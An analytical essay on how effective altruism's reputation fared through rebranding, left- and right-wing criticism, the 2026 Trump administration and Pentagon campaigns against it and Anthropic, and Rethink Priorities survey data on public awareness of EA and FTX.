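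This suspicion can become impossible to satisfy, though. Reletter's listing for Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, *AI PANIC*, includes an issue on a study of which AI harms would mobilize the public. She presents the study as insight into a shift in "AI doomers' messaging" after years of "human extinction" narratives. If she sees talk of extinction as scaremongering and any change of subject as a tactic, advocates can't word their concerns in a way she would consider sincere.

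### Opposite conclusions from the same connections

Critics on the left and right start from much the same facts about money and people, but they disagree about what the supposed hidden movement wants.

Jacob Davis, writing in Jacobin in November 2026, thinks the effective altruism movement's main aim is to support itself. Of the roughly $840 million that Coefficient Giving granted in 2025, nearly $490 million (about 58%) went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, while 18% went to global health and development. Davis argues that the money sustains conferences, think tanks and fellowships for a small, privileged group around the tech industry, and that the movement's founding principles now rank third or fourth among its priorities.

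The figures are good evidence for continuity of funding but not for concealment, since Davis took them from a public database of EA grants. Davis also argues that AI safety can hardly be neglected when Anthropic has just gone public at around $1.5 trillion. But most of what investors put into Anthropic pays for building and selling AI, so the valuation is little evidence of whether safety research has enough money.

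Torres regards the movement as a cult, and the long essay *Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult — Here's Why* (December 2025) argues the case. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, September 2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warns that its public offering will bring EA billions of dollars. The prediction about money is plausible, but the description of the company rests on Dario Amodei having been among the first effective altruists. The Anthropic employee's account of a company far less "EA-flavored" than real EA organizations fits the evidence better.

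The September essay has more evidence about the movement's image. According to Torres, a whistleblower at a public relations firm revealed that MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote *What We Owe the Future* while he was telling television viewers that he gave away half his income. Torres adds that the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent organization bought an $18.5 million estate in Oxfordshire, and that most of the movement learned of it from a tweet by Torres. If this is right, leaders were taking care over their image in 2022. But the book budget paid to spread the word "longtermism", so it is poor support for the idea that the movement prefers to work under other names.

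From another part of the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite took up the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The word "return" in the title is at odds with the idea that the movement had successfully disguised itself.

Critics on the right think the movement wants to keep AI from everyone else. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its "doomsayers" to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Sankar is an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, so he has his own interest in how governments regulate AI. Fortune (November 2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", his term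 for a network funded by Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, among others. Moskovitz was still giving, but Bankman-Fried's fund had stopped making grants three years earlier.

Connor Williams sees the same ties as Sankar but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies, and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that "humanists" should lead instead. Dan Hendrycks raises a related worry in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), warning that utilitarians at AI companies picture a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Both think the danger from AI is real and the movement is part of the problem.

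Sankar and Williams can both be partly right, because effective altruism plainly includes both people who build frontier AI and people who want to stop them. "Same aims" is therefore the weakest part of the rebrand charge, since it treats the movement as a single actor with a single plan. Hendrycks is a counterexample to the assumption that funding shows shared aims. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which received more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy, yet he wrote an essay attacking a philosophy that many effective altruists hold.

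### Critics who set the label aside

In *EA Safety*, the blogger Venkatesh Rao (2026) uses the term "EA formation" for a landscape that includes philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, existential risk research, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. He thinks it matters whether someone has absorbed a recognizable set of ideas and methods and acts on them, not whether they are a formal member, since no formal membership exists.

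Rao has friends in this world and thinks its stated goals are mostly decent. He objects to a style of reasoning in which people express doubt in numbers, such as 60% confidence instead of 80%, but rarely question the framework that produces those numbers. Choices about what counts as value, or who is entitled to set priorities, go unexamined. A grantmaker that changes its name remains open to this criticism unless it also changes how it reasons.

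The concept is so broad that almost nobody who works on AI risk can show that it doesn't apply to them. A civil servant who estimates the probability of a disaster may have learned to do so from an insurance textbook. Rao could avoid most of this problem by criticizing particular arguments and leaving out the intellectual background of the people who make them.

Gyges's polemic *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (2026) goes much further. Gyges writes that people have worked for years to distance AI safety from its origins around Yudkowsky, and that everyone else in the field is "in effect, a smokescreen" for the core group. On that view, even a researcher with no connection to Berkeley adds to the smokescreen, so independence counts as evidence for the claim, and no finding about funders, staff or aims could count against it.

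Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, from September 2026, handles a suspicious background more usefully. The writer found the popular versions of these ideas a mixture of the absurd and the nonsensical, and said it gave him "a lot of pause" that so many people who fear AI belong to that world. But he added that the absurdity of the ideas does not mean AI is fine.

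Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic two months before his equity vested because he feared that AI labs were risking everyone's lives. More than a hundred million people saw his announcement within a day. Goertzel (2026) responded with a column, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, objecting that the press had wrongly presented Coxon as an ordinary programmer frightened by his own work. According to Goertzel, Coxon had held these fears, and belonged to the network that publicized them, before he joined the company.

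Goertzel's point has some merit. A convert's alarm tells outsiders more than the alarm of someone who arrived already worried, so Coxon's alarm is weaker evidence than it seemed to readers who took him for a convert. But his history doesn't change what he saw at the labs, and he gave up a good deal of money to leave, which makes a publicity stunt less likely. Goertzel himself thought Coxon's fear was heartfelt. By the standards of the TESCREAL critique, Goertzel's own background is also more suspect than Coxon's, because he wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*.

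### Is AI safety a separate field by now?

People in AI safety often reply that the field has outgrown effective altruism and that many of its members never joined. Some certainly didn't. Hinton came to his fears through his own research. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the social effects of algorithms, "takes long-term risks seriously" but criticizes both longtermism and effective altruism as guides to how AI affects society.

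The size of this group is unclear, since there seems to be no public count of how many people working on AI safety ever considered themselves effective altruists. Zabel's impression, from 2022 and 2023, was that a surprisingly large share of the people working full-time on existential risk had come through EA. That share has probably fallen, because the field has since grown and recruited from a public that has used chatbots, but nobody has shown by how much. The broadening also seems unfinished. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may not achieve its goals without a wider base of support.

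The reply also addresses only one of the four claims. New recruits make the field's opinions more independent, but not its finances. Coefficient Giving may still fund the salary of a researcher who has never been to an EA meeting. She is not a disguised effective altruist, but her employer has a reason to avoid offending its funder.

Some of the best evidence that more than the name has changed comes from effective altruists who regret the change. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the word "rebranding" for people who have moved from EA to AI safety. It complains that prominent organizations and individuals now treat making AI go well as all that matters, and think EA's ideas have no further use now that they have pointed them to the right problem. According to the post, they want political alliances so broad that a niche philosophy would get in the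 way. The post grants that this is not a mistake for everyone, but calls it a dangerous path to go too far down.

If AI safety were only effective altruism under another name, its adherents would have no reason to mourn. An opponent of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, saw a similar change from the outside. He wrote in *The past and future of AI safety* that the effective altruists who came out of the fight over the bill differed from those who went in, because more traditional arguments about terrorism, social media and party politics had absorbed their "sci-fi logic". He meant this as a criticism, but small movements usually change in this way when they gain allies.

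### What disavowal achieved

None of these critics visibly softened after an organization changed its name. Torres attacked longtermism as a marketing exercise in 2022, and in October 2026 was still promising to explain "how Effective Altruism is taking over the world" (Torres, 2026, *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?*). Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, complained that a documentary had treated Yudkowsky, whom she described as the author of a Harry Potter fanfic, as a counterpart to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The newsletter writer who attacked the journalism fellowship gave Coefficient Giving's old and new names in the same sentence.

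This is weaker evidence than it looks. Critics who lose interest usually stop writing without announcing it, so the ones still publishing are those who have not been won over. The organizations were also trying to persuade donors, officials and applicants who had no firm opinion, rather than Torres, and essays by committed opponents cannot show how those people reacted.

The essays, both published on September 17, 2026, do show that the field's growing power attracts scrutiny whatever names it uses. Both writers looked into the background of people who had become important. Rao had treated the rationalists as amusing neighbors for almost twenty years before coming to think they were too consequential to ignore. The Talking Points Memo writer had been loosely aware of some of these communities but saw no need to learn more until people began to panic about AI.

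Disavowing effective altruism (EA) created a new complaint. Before the Wired profile, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum might have thought Anthropic too close to the movement or not close enough. Afterwards the argument was about whether its president had been honest, and much of the anger came from people who liked both the company and EA. One commenter urged everyone with EA ties to admit them, arguing that evasive answers confirm what hostile critics already believe. Others replied that the label does harm in Silicon Valley, where people connect it with Bankman-Fried and with the OpenAI board's brief removal of Sam Altman in 2023. Both sides could be right, since admitting to a label can do harm even if being caught denying it can do more.

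Coefficient Giving changed its whole name eight months later and told the same forum plainly that its relationship with EA had not changed. The announcement drew no comparable anger, but many readers there depend on its grants and so had reasons to soften their criticism.

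## How officials and opponents of regulation used the label

By September 2026, when the Trump administration began a campaign against effective altruism, many of its targets had dropped the name or had never used it. Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving, and Anthropic's leaders had long kept their distance from the movement. This gave them little protection, because officials went on using the old label. Investors, journalists and politicians had been turning it into a term of attack since late 2023, for quite different reasons:

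| Date | Attack | Main ground | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Marc Andreessen's manifesto | Slowing AI costs lives | Any restraint on AI |
| October 2023 | Politico's reports on AI advisers in Washington | Funding ties | Licensing and other AI rules |
| November 2023 | Blame for the dismissal of Sam Altman | Two directors' ties to EA | Control of OpenAI |
| November 2025 | David Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Funding ties, including FTX | AI regulation |
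| February 2026 | Pete Hegseth's statement on Anthropic | A contract dispute | Military use of AI |
| September 2026 | "Americanism, not effective altruism" | Denial of the danger, and competition with China | The pace of AI development |

### Late 2023

Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He argued that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and that holding it back was therefore "a form of murder". He then listed his enemies, which he said were bad ideas rather than bad people. According to 404 Media, he described a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology under various names, and the first name he listed was "existential risk".

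Andreessen attacked the phrase "existential risk" itself, which later officials rarely did. But his list also included "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management", so an advocate who switched from "existential risk" to "risk management" would still have been using a term on it. He objected to restraint, and his objection did not depend on FTX or effective altruism. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that he would have made a powerful case if he had stopped at the lives AI could save and left out the enemies.

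Politico had begun a more damaging line of criticism, about funding, on October 13. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship. Bordelon was concerned that the network might push lawmakers to focus on an AI apocalypse at the expense of other problems, and might benefit leading AI companies with ties to the same funder.

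A funder's influence over the people who write AI rules is a fair subject for reporters. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, argued that the licensing system Open Philanthropy's network favored would entrench existing monopolies because only a few companies could cope with it, as The New American relayed from Politico. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, said that Horizon was a separate organization and denied that his employer had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. The separation was recent, since Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy. Horizon also got its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

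In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) described this influence as covert. That is an overstatement, because the funder listed its grants in a published database, although a senator's constituents were unlikely to check it.

A later Politico report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, has some of the best testimony that the money affected what people in Washington thought. A researcher on AI and biosecurity said that constant repetition was pushing lawmakers to focus on existential risk, and that the debate had skipped research on the question "Is there risk?" The researcher spoke anonymously for fear of losing funding. That fear is a sign of a funder's power, but the anonymity means that nobody outside Politico can check the account.

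These reports would have embarrassed Open Philanthropy even if FTX had never existed. The public was probably more willing to believe them because it had just watched a large EA donor go on trial.

In November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of a leading EA charity. The other two, the OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, were not known as effective altruists. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI investor, publicly blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism, which he called a religion.

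There is little evidence for that explanation. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and found that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman withheld information from the board, which would worry a director of any philosophy. But investors who had nearly lost a great deal of money formed their opinions before the review. For them, the episode may have damaged the label more than FTX did, because it suggested that effective altruists on a company's board might wreck it.

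### From "hand-wringing" to an "industrial complex"

The second Trump administration opposed AI safety rules before it said much about effective altruism. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their competitors. Neither argument relied on effective altruism or its ties to Sam Bankman-Fried.

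Sacks added the movement that November. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that he drew on Weiss-Blatt's research into hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk and their donors, who had together given more than $1 billion. Sacks used this research to explain why Americans distrust AI. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and attributed the American result to "propaganda money".

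The comparison can't support that conclusion, because China and the United States also differ in press freedom, recent economic growth and much else that affects how people feel about new technology. To show that the donors' money changed public opinion, Sacks would have needed evidence that opinion moved where or when they spent it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about.

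Sacks's attack relied on FTX more than the earlier ones did, because Bankman-Fried's name made the other donors look suspect. Most of the argument was still about Moskovitz, whom nobody had accused of fraud. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of AI and wanted to realize its "huge potential upsides". It had renamed its AI program the month before, partly to stop people from thinking it was against technology.

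### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the label in February 2026, at the end of a contract dispute with Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon set a deadline for the company to allow unrestricted use, and Dario Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). That designation usually applies to companies with links to foreign adversaries.

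*Department of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces Hegseth's statement. He accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" while trying to "strong-arm the United States military into submission". He also called the company's philosophy "defective altruism". His main demand was "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose".

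The people using these insults also have a serious argument. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and voters can remove the politicians who direct it. A supplier that writes further limits into its terms of service takes some of that decision for itself, even though voters can't remove its executives. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* puts the objection in terms of EA. It accepts that people may try to calculate the right moral position, but objects when they think this entitles them to impose that position on a government. But suppliers commonly refuse to sell on terms they dislike, and the government can buy from somebody else.

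The history of the contract makes it unlikely that effective altruism caused the dispute. Wired described Anthropic's EA ties in March 2025. That summer, a speaker in a Hoover Institution discussion said, the Defense Department expanded its contract with the company to as much as $200 million, with very similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department therefore accepted both the ties and the limits, and it objected to the ties only after it no longer wanted the limits. Neither FTX nor human extinction was at issue. Trump attacked the company in the same dispute without mentioning EA, calling its people "Leftwing nut jobs".

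In August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic (PBS News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). By September 25, however, the company had lost its legal fight to remove the Defense Department's "supply-chain risk" designation (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

### The campaign of September 2026

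Coxon's warning about the AI labs, made after he left Anthropic, prompted the next dispute. On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defense conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of predictions about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He argued that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could deal with the possible harms. In Claims Journal's account of the speech, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), Michael criticizes Anthropic at some length but never mentions effective altruism.

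By September 15 he was making much the same case but using the label, telling Fox News that EA and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. A second post, on September 16, showed Trump with a raised fist over the Pentagon and promised that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) traced one of the department's posts to an account called DoWCTO, an apparent reference to Michael's job.

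The administration wanted to resist calls for slower AI development, which several leaders of AI companies had just made. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all sided with Amodei after AI agents hacked outside companies. None of those three is an obvious spokesman for effective altruism, and Altman had been ousted for five days by a board that his supporters accused of following it. By attacking the philosophy, officials could treat their disagreement with much of the AI industry as one with a sect.

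Trump disputed the claim of danger. He told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the AI will not be taking over the rest of the world," and called the whole thing a hoax. He offered no evidence, but he did answer the warning, which calling it un-American does not do.

A memo that circulated in the White House the following week accused EA of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans. The shrimp refer to effective altruists' interest in animal suffering. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported that a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House wrote the memo. It named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. It also mentioned Bankman-Fried but did not connect him with the other charges.

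The line about "future hypothetical people" is the closest the memo's quoted passages come to longtermism, and it doesn't use the word. A funder can't prevent this attack by deleting "longtermism" from its website, because a critic can describe the idea in plain English and make it sound worse.

Conservative writers gave FTX a larger role. Strom (2026) makes the connection in the headline *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*. The financial claim has a basis, since FTX was a large early investor in Anthropic, but the bankruptcy estate later sold the stake. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* offers a more careful argument for the spiritual claim, that someone who took EA's reasoning to an extreme could justify a massive fraud by the good they might do with the proceeds. This is a reason to watch how effective altruists handle other people's money,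 but it has no bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control.

In October, Wang (2026) alleged in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that a network of political committees, philanthropies and research groups had made a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. Advocacy groups that share a goal normally coordinate, so the allegation matters mainly if these groups hid who was paying. The label was still in use in December, when Atwell (2026) attacked the movement in *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism*, published on the conservative site Townhall.

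### Loyalty, private money and China

Some of the hostility comes from a real disagreement about ethics. Compact published a conservative case against EA that begins with a parent who cares more about a daughter's smile than a stranger's. It argues that people owe most to those near them, whereas EA treats that preference as a defect. Plenty of philosophers would agree with Compact, and they would have disagreed with Peter Singer well before FTX existed. Singer replied to the Pentagon in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026), pointing to donations through GiveWell that he said should save more than 340,000 lives. This defends the charities well but doesn't answer Compact's complaint, which was about whose lives should come first. The dispute also doesn't settle how to regulate AI, since people who put their own families first can fear the technology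 too.

Concern about private influence applies more directly to AI policy, and it has grown with the amount of money involved. Compact counted $1.25 billion in grants from six EA-aligned funders in 2025. Pirate Wires (2026) predicted that philanthropy would receive well over $100 billion if the big AI companies went public at high valuations, and that employees who had asked the government to slow their employers down would control much of it. Even someone who agrees with those employees might not want them to have so much power over public policy. The same concern applies to their opponents. The industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, launched with $100 million to defend the growth of AI, and voters did not choose its donors either. An official who objects only to one side's money is objecting to the policies it supports rather than to private influence.

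The officials' strongest point about China is that the United States could lose its lead if it slowed down alone. That could have military consequences, and a reasonable person could accept some risk from AI to avoid them. The administration also feared that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI companies had lifted, according to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The proposal Trump rejected that month was for an international slowdown, which would avoid the problem of slowing down alone if China complied. The central questions are whether China would comply and how anyone could check, and a person's view of effective altruism doesn't help to answer them.

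Erwin's *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race* makes a much weaker version of the argument. It compares the movement to hippies who wanted America to destroy its own nuclear weapons, and cites the movement's principle of helping all of mankind. But effective altruists tend to support export controls on advanced chips to China, which people who wanted China to win would be unlikely to do. The Washington Examiner notes that national security hawks also support these controls.

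### Signs of effect

The attacks did some visible damage. Months before the memo, people at Anthropic asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, and White House officials advised against it. One senior official told Curi and Caputo that "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. The official was in a position to know how the White House saw Amodei, so the remark is useful evidence about elites. But it is poor evidence about the label, because "weird" could refer to Amodei's manner, politics or warnings as easily as to effective altruism. Curi and Caputo also report that the White House thinks Anthropic employs too many liberals and "strange Californians".

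Other parts of the government treated Anthropic differently. By September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was calling the conflict with the company a "kerfuffle" that was over, and Michael said he was glad the company had fixed its issues with the rest of the government. The Pentagon still wanted unconstrained use and called Anthropic a risk. The company's connection to EA was the same in both cases, so the difference is easier to explain by what each department wanted from it. Platformer also reported that officials who had all but sneered at AI safety in 2025 began to reconsider a year later because of a powerful new model.

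VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with EA ties, to a senior post at the new US AI Safety Institute. The staff were not seeking a contract or protecting an AI company, so their reaction suggests that his EA ties had hurt his standing among some government scientists. The Commerce Department still appointed him in April.

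The label's effect on the fate of any bill is harder to establish, because industry lobbying, disputes between Congress and the states, and fear of China also affect AI legislation. Forlini reported a worry that the campaign could break up the agreement forming between the parties, while Curi and Caputo described AI safety as a bipartisan issue even as the memo was circulating. Public anxiety also seemed to grow during the campaign, but the polls were taken in a month of alarming news about AI, so they can't show that the attacks backfired.

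An attack can also help its target. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored an AI safety bill, as the first congressional candidate it would oppose. Bores had been far from the front of a crowded primary, and the attention boosted his campaign, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. The boost is better evidence of voters' view of the AI industry than of their view of EA, but it is a reason not to assume that every expensive attack works.

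Conservative advocates of AI regulation may have the most to lose from being associated with effective altruism. Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, leads Humans First, a group that called for careful regulation of AI. In May 2026 the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* asked whether she was the "witting or unwitting" conservative face of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Sacks made a similar accusation against the group on X. Conservatives would learn little new about Amodei, a San Francisco executive, from hearing him called an effective altruist. But Kremer's usefulness to the cause depends on conservatives believing that she is one of them, and the accusation challenges that belief, whatever her group calls itself.

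## Surveys of what the public knows and thinks

In the spring of 2025, only about one American adult in a hundred could explain what effective altruism (EA) was, so the accusation against Kremer would have meant little to most Americans. That estimate comes from Elsey's (2025) analysis of the second round of Pulse, a Rethink Priorities survey that about 5,600 American adults answered between February and April. Rethink Priorities is close to the EA movement and also runs its annual survey of members, so it has some reason to want flattering results. But it publishes its methods, and its checks produce a much lower estimate of EA awareness than a simpler poll would.

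### How many people know the words

People often tell pollsters they have heard of things they haven't, because they recognize the individual words or don't want to look ignorant. Pulse therefore measures awareness in stages. Respondents first pick the terms they have heard of from a list, which measures claimed awareness. Those who pick "Effective Altruism" then say whether they have at least a basic understanding of it and, if so, explain it in their own words. An explanation that loosely alludes to the movement's ideas counts as permissive awareness. Stringent awareness requires an unambiguous reference to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to a person or scandal connected with EA. Definitions copied from the internet don't count.

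The list also includes an invented term, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which 8% of adults claimed to know. The 2024 round included an invented name, Jim Spacer. *Pulse 2024* reports that about 2% claimed to have heard of him, roughly as many as claimed to have heard of William MacAskill or Nick Bostrom.

In a sample of 5,600, the 2025 estimates amount to about 670 people who would say they had heard of EA and about 56 who could clearly show it. Rethink Priorities has found a similar gap since before FTX collapsed. Its first large national survey, described in *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, dates from April 2022:

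| Survey | Claimed awareness | Permissive | Stringent |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | – | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% |

The checks changed somewhat over the years, so the apparent decline may not be real, but nothing in the table suggests that the scandal made EA widely known. A poll that stops at the first stage can give a very different impression. In 2023, for example, YouGov found that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism.

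In both rounds of Pulse, only 5% claimed to have heard of "longtermism", fewer than claimed to have heard of the invented term. Some people may still know the word, since the invented term is a phrase of three familiar words and probably attracts more false recognition than one odd noun. If claims about "longtermism" are as inflated as claims about EA, where 12% shrinks to 1–2%, then between 0.4% and 0.8% of adults really know it. A word that obscure can hardly have a bad reputation with the general public, so an advocate who cuts it from a leaflet may make the leaflet clearer but won't be avoiding any widespread public hostility.

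Far more people have heard of the scandal than of the movement. In 2025, 16% of adults claimed to know of FTX and 20% of Sam Bankman-Fried, down from 19% and 22% the year before. Even if everyone who knew EA by the permissive standard had also heard of FTX, at least seven in eight of those who claimed to know of FTX could not have explained EA. Most of them therefore could not have connected the cryptocurrency fraud to the movement.

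These figures are somewhat old. The administration's campaign against effective altruism began about 17 months after the second round ended, and Anthropic's stock market listing came after that. Both probably made the movement better known. Rethink Priorities doesn't seem to have published a 2026 round, and no other pollster seems to have asked Americans about effective altruism since the campaign started.

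### What people who know EA think of it

Among the few people who knew EA in 2025, 65–70% felt at least slightly positive about it and 20–28% felt negative, depending on the threshold for counting as knowing it. These percentages are imprecise because so few people qualified. With 56 people, the usual 95% margin of error for the 65% figure is about 12 points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 53% and 77%.

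Rethink Priorities gave the counts for the 2024 round in a comment. Of 4,890 adults, 39 met the stringent standard and another 34 met only the permissive one. Of the 39, 51% were positive about EA and 38% negative, with a margin of error of about 16 points on the first figure. The positive share rose to at least 65% a year later, but samples this small could easily produce that rise by chance, and Elsey found no reliable change.

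In 2025, among people with stringent awareness, those who had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who hadn't. If the two groups held the same opinion of EA, a gap that large would appear by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The gap was similar in the permissive group, 4.5 compared with 5.5, but that group includes everyone in the stringent group, so the result is not independent confirmation.

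In the 2024 survey, nine respondents alluded to FTX when they explained what EA was, and all nine disliked EA. They made up more than half of everyone with a negative view. If the published percentages are simple shares of the 39, then 20 people were positive and 15 negative, or 20 and 6 without those nine. FTX accounts for much of the hostility in this tiny group, but the nine were only about one in 540 of the 4,890 adults surveyed.

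It is less clear that FTX changed anyone's mind. When a reader asked about the 2025 result, Rethink Priorities replied that most people with a negative view of EA had heard of FTX, but warned against concluding that news of FTX would turn EA's admirers against it. Some critics may have first heard of EA through the scandal, so they had no earlier good opinion to lose. People who follow financial scandals may also already be more skeptical of ambitious philanthropists.

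A reader of the 2024 results asked why Rethink Priorities had not pointed out that people seem to like EA less the more they know about it, since 70% of the permissive group viewed it positively, compared with 51% of the stringent group. The researchers replied that the thresholds reflect how sure they are that a respondent has encountered EA, not how much the respondent knows about it. Anyone who mentioned a link between EA and FTX qualified for the stringent group, even if the rest of their explanation was wrong, so that group was bound to contain more people who knew of the FTX connection.

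Pulse also gave a short description of EA to people who hadn't heard of it. In 2025, 57% reacted positively, down from 64% the year before, while 36% were neutral and 7% reacted negatively. FTX probably doesn't explain the drop, because the description didn't mention it and these people were new to EA. Positive reactions fell from 73% to 67% among Democrats and from 59% to 50% among Republicans, who were already the least enthusiastic group before the administration turned on EA. The description used charity comparisons as its example and mentioned AI only at the end, so the result is a poor guide to how people feel about EA's work on AI.

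### The campus surveys and a disputed denominator

The scandal was more likely to do damage at universities, because EA recruits heavily there. Rethink Priorities surveyed students from November 2022 to February 2023, soon after FTX collapsed. *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* first reported that 18 respondents, or 1.1% of the whole sample, mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what effective altruism meant or where they had first heard of it.

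A reader objected that most students had never encountered EA and so could hardly have connected it with anything. Only 233 had encountered it, and 18 out of 233 is 7.7%. While checking this, the post's author found that five of the 18 were not among the 233, so the correct figure is 13 out of 233, or 5.6%. The post now has the right count but still gives the share of the total as 1.1%, which matches the old 18, instead of about 0.8%.

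The right denominator depends on the question. The share of all students shows how far the scandal had spread on campus. An organizer who wants to know how often a student who has heard of EA will think of FTX needs the share among those students, which is 5.6%, with a margin of about 3 points. The reader also pointed out that both figures miss some students whose opinion had dropped, because a student can think less of EA and still define it without mentioning Bankman-Fried. A direct question about whether people had concerns about EA would have been better.

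The 5.6% rate also helps explain why people inside the movement may overestimate the damage. An organizer who talks to 40 students who know EA has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.944^40) of meeting at least one who brings up FTX, and will probably remember that conversation more than the others. Even so, university group organizers polled by the Centre for Effective Altruism in May 2023 rated their worry about their group's image on campus at an average of only 3.8 out of 10. Two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect, though one thought this might change in the fall.

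National surveys from the same period found much the same. About 99% of the people who were aware of EA did not mention FTX, and attitudes among them may even have improved after the collapse. Those who also knew of FTX had a much lower opinion of EA, though the estimate was very uncertain. By the summer of 2024, nine of the 73 people who met either threshold mentioned FTX. Bankman-Fried's trial, held between the two surveys, may have strengthened the association, but the surveys may also have counted awareness differently.

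### How effective altruists reacted

The scandal had a clearer effect on effective altruists themselves. Rethink Priorities added questions about FTX to its annual survey of the movement in December 2022, and 1,312 people answered them. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the EA community 0.54 points lower than they remembered it being at the start of November. Memory can exaggerate such a change, but the survey had opened before the collapse, and people who answered after it also gave lower ratings than those who answered before.

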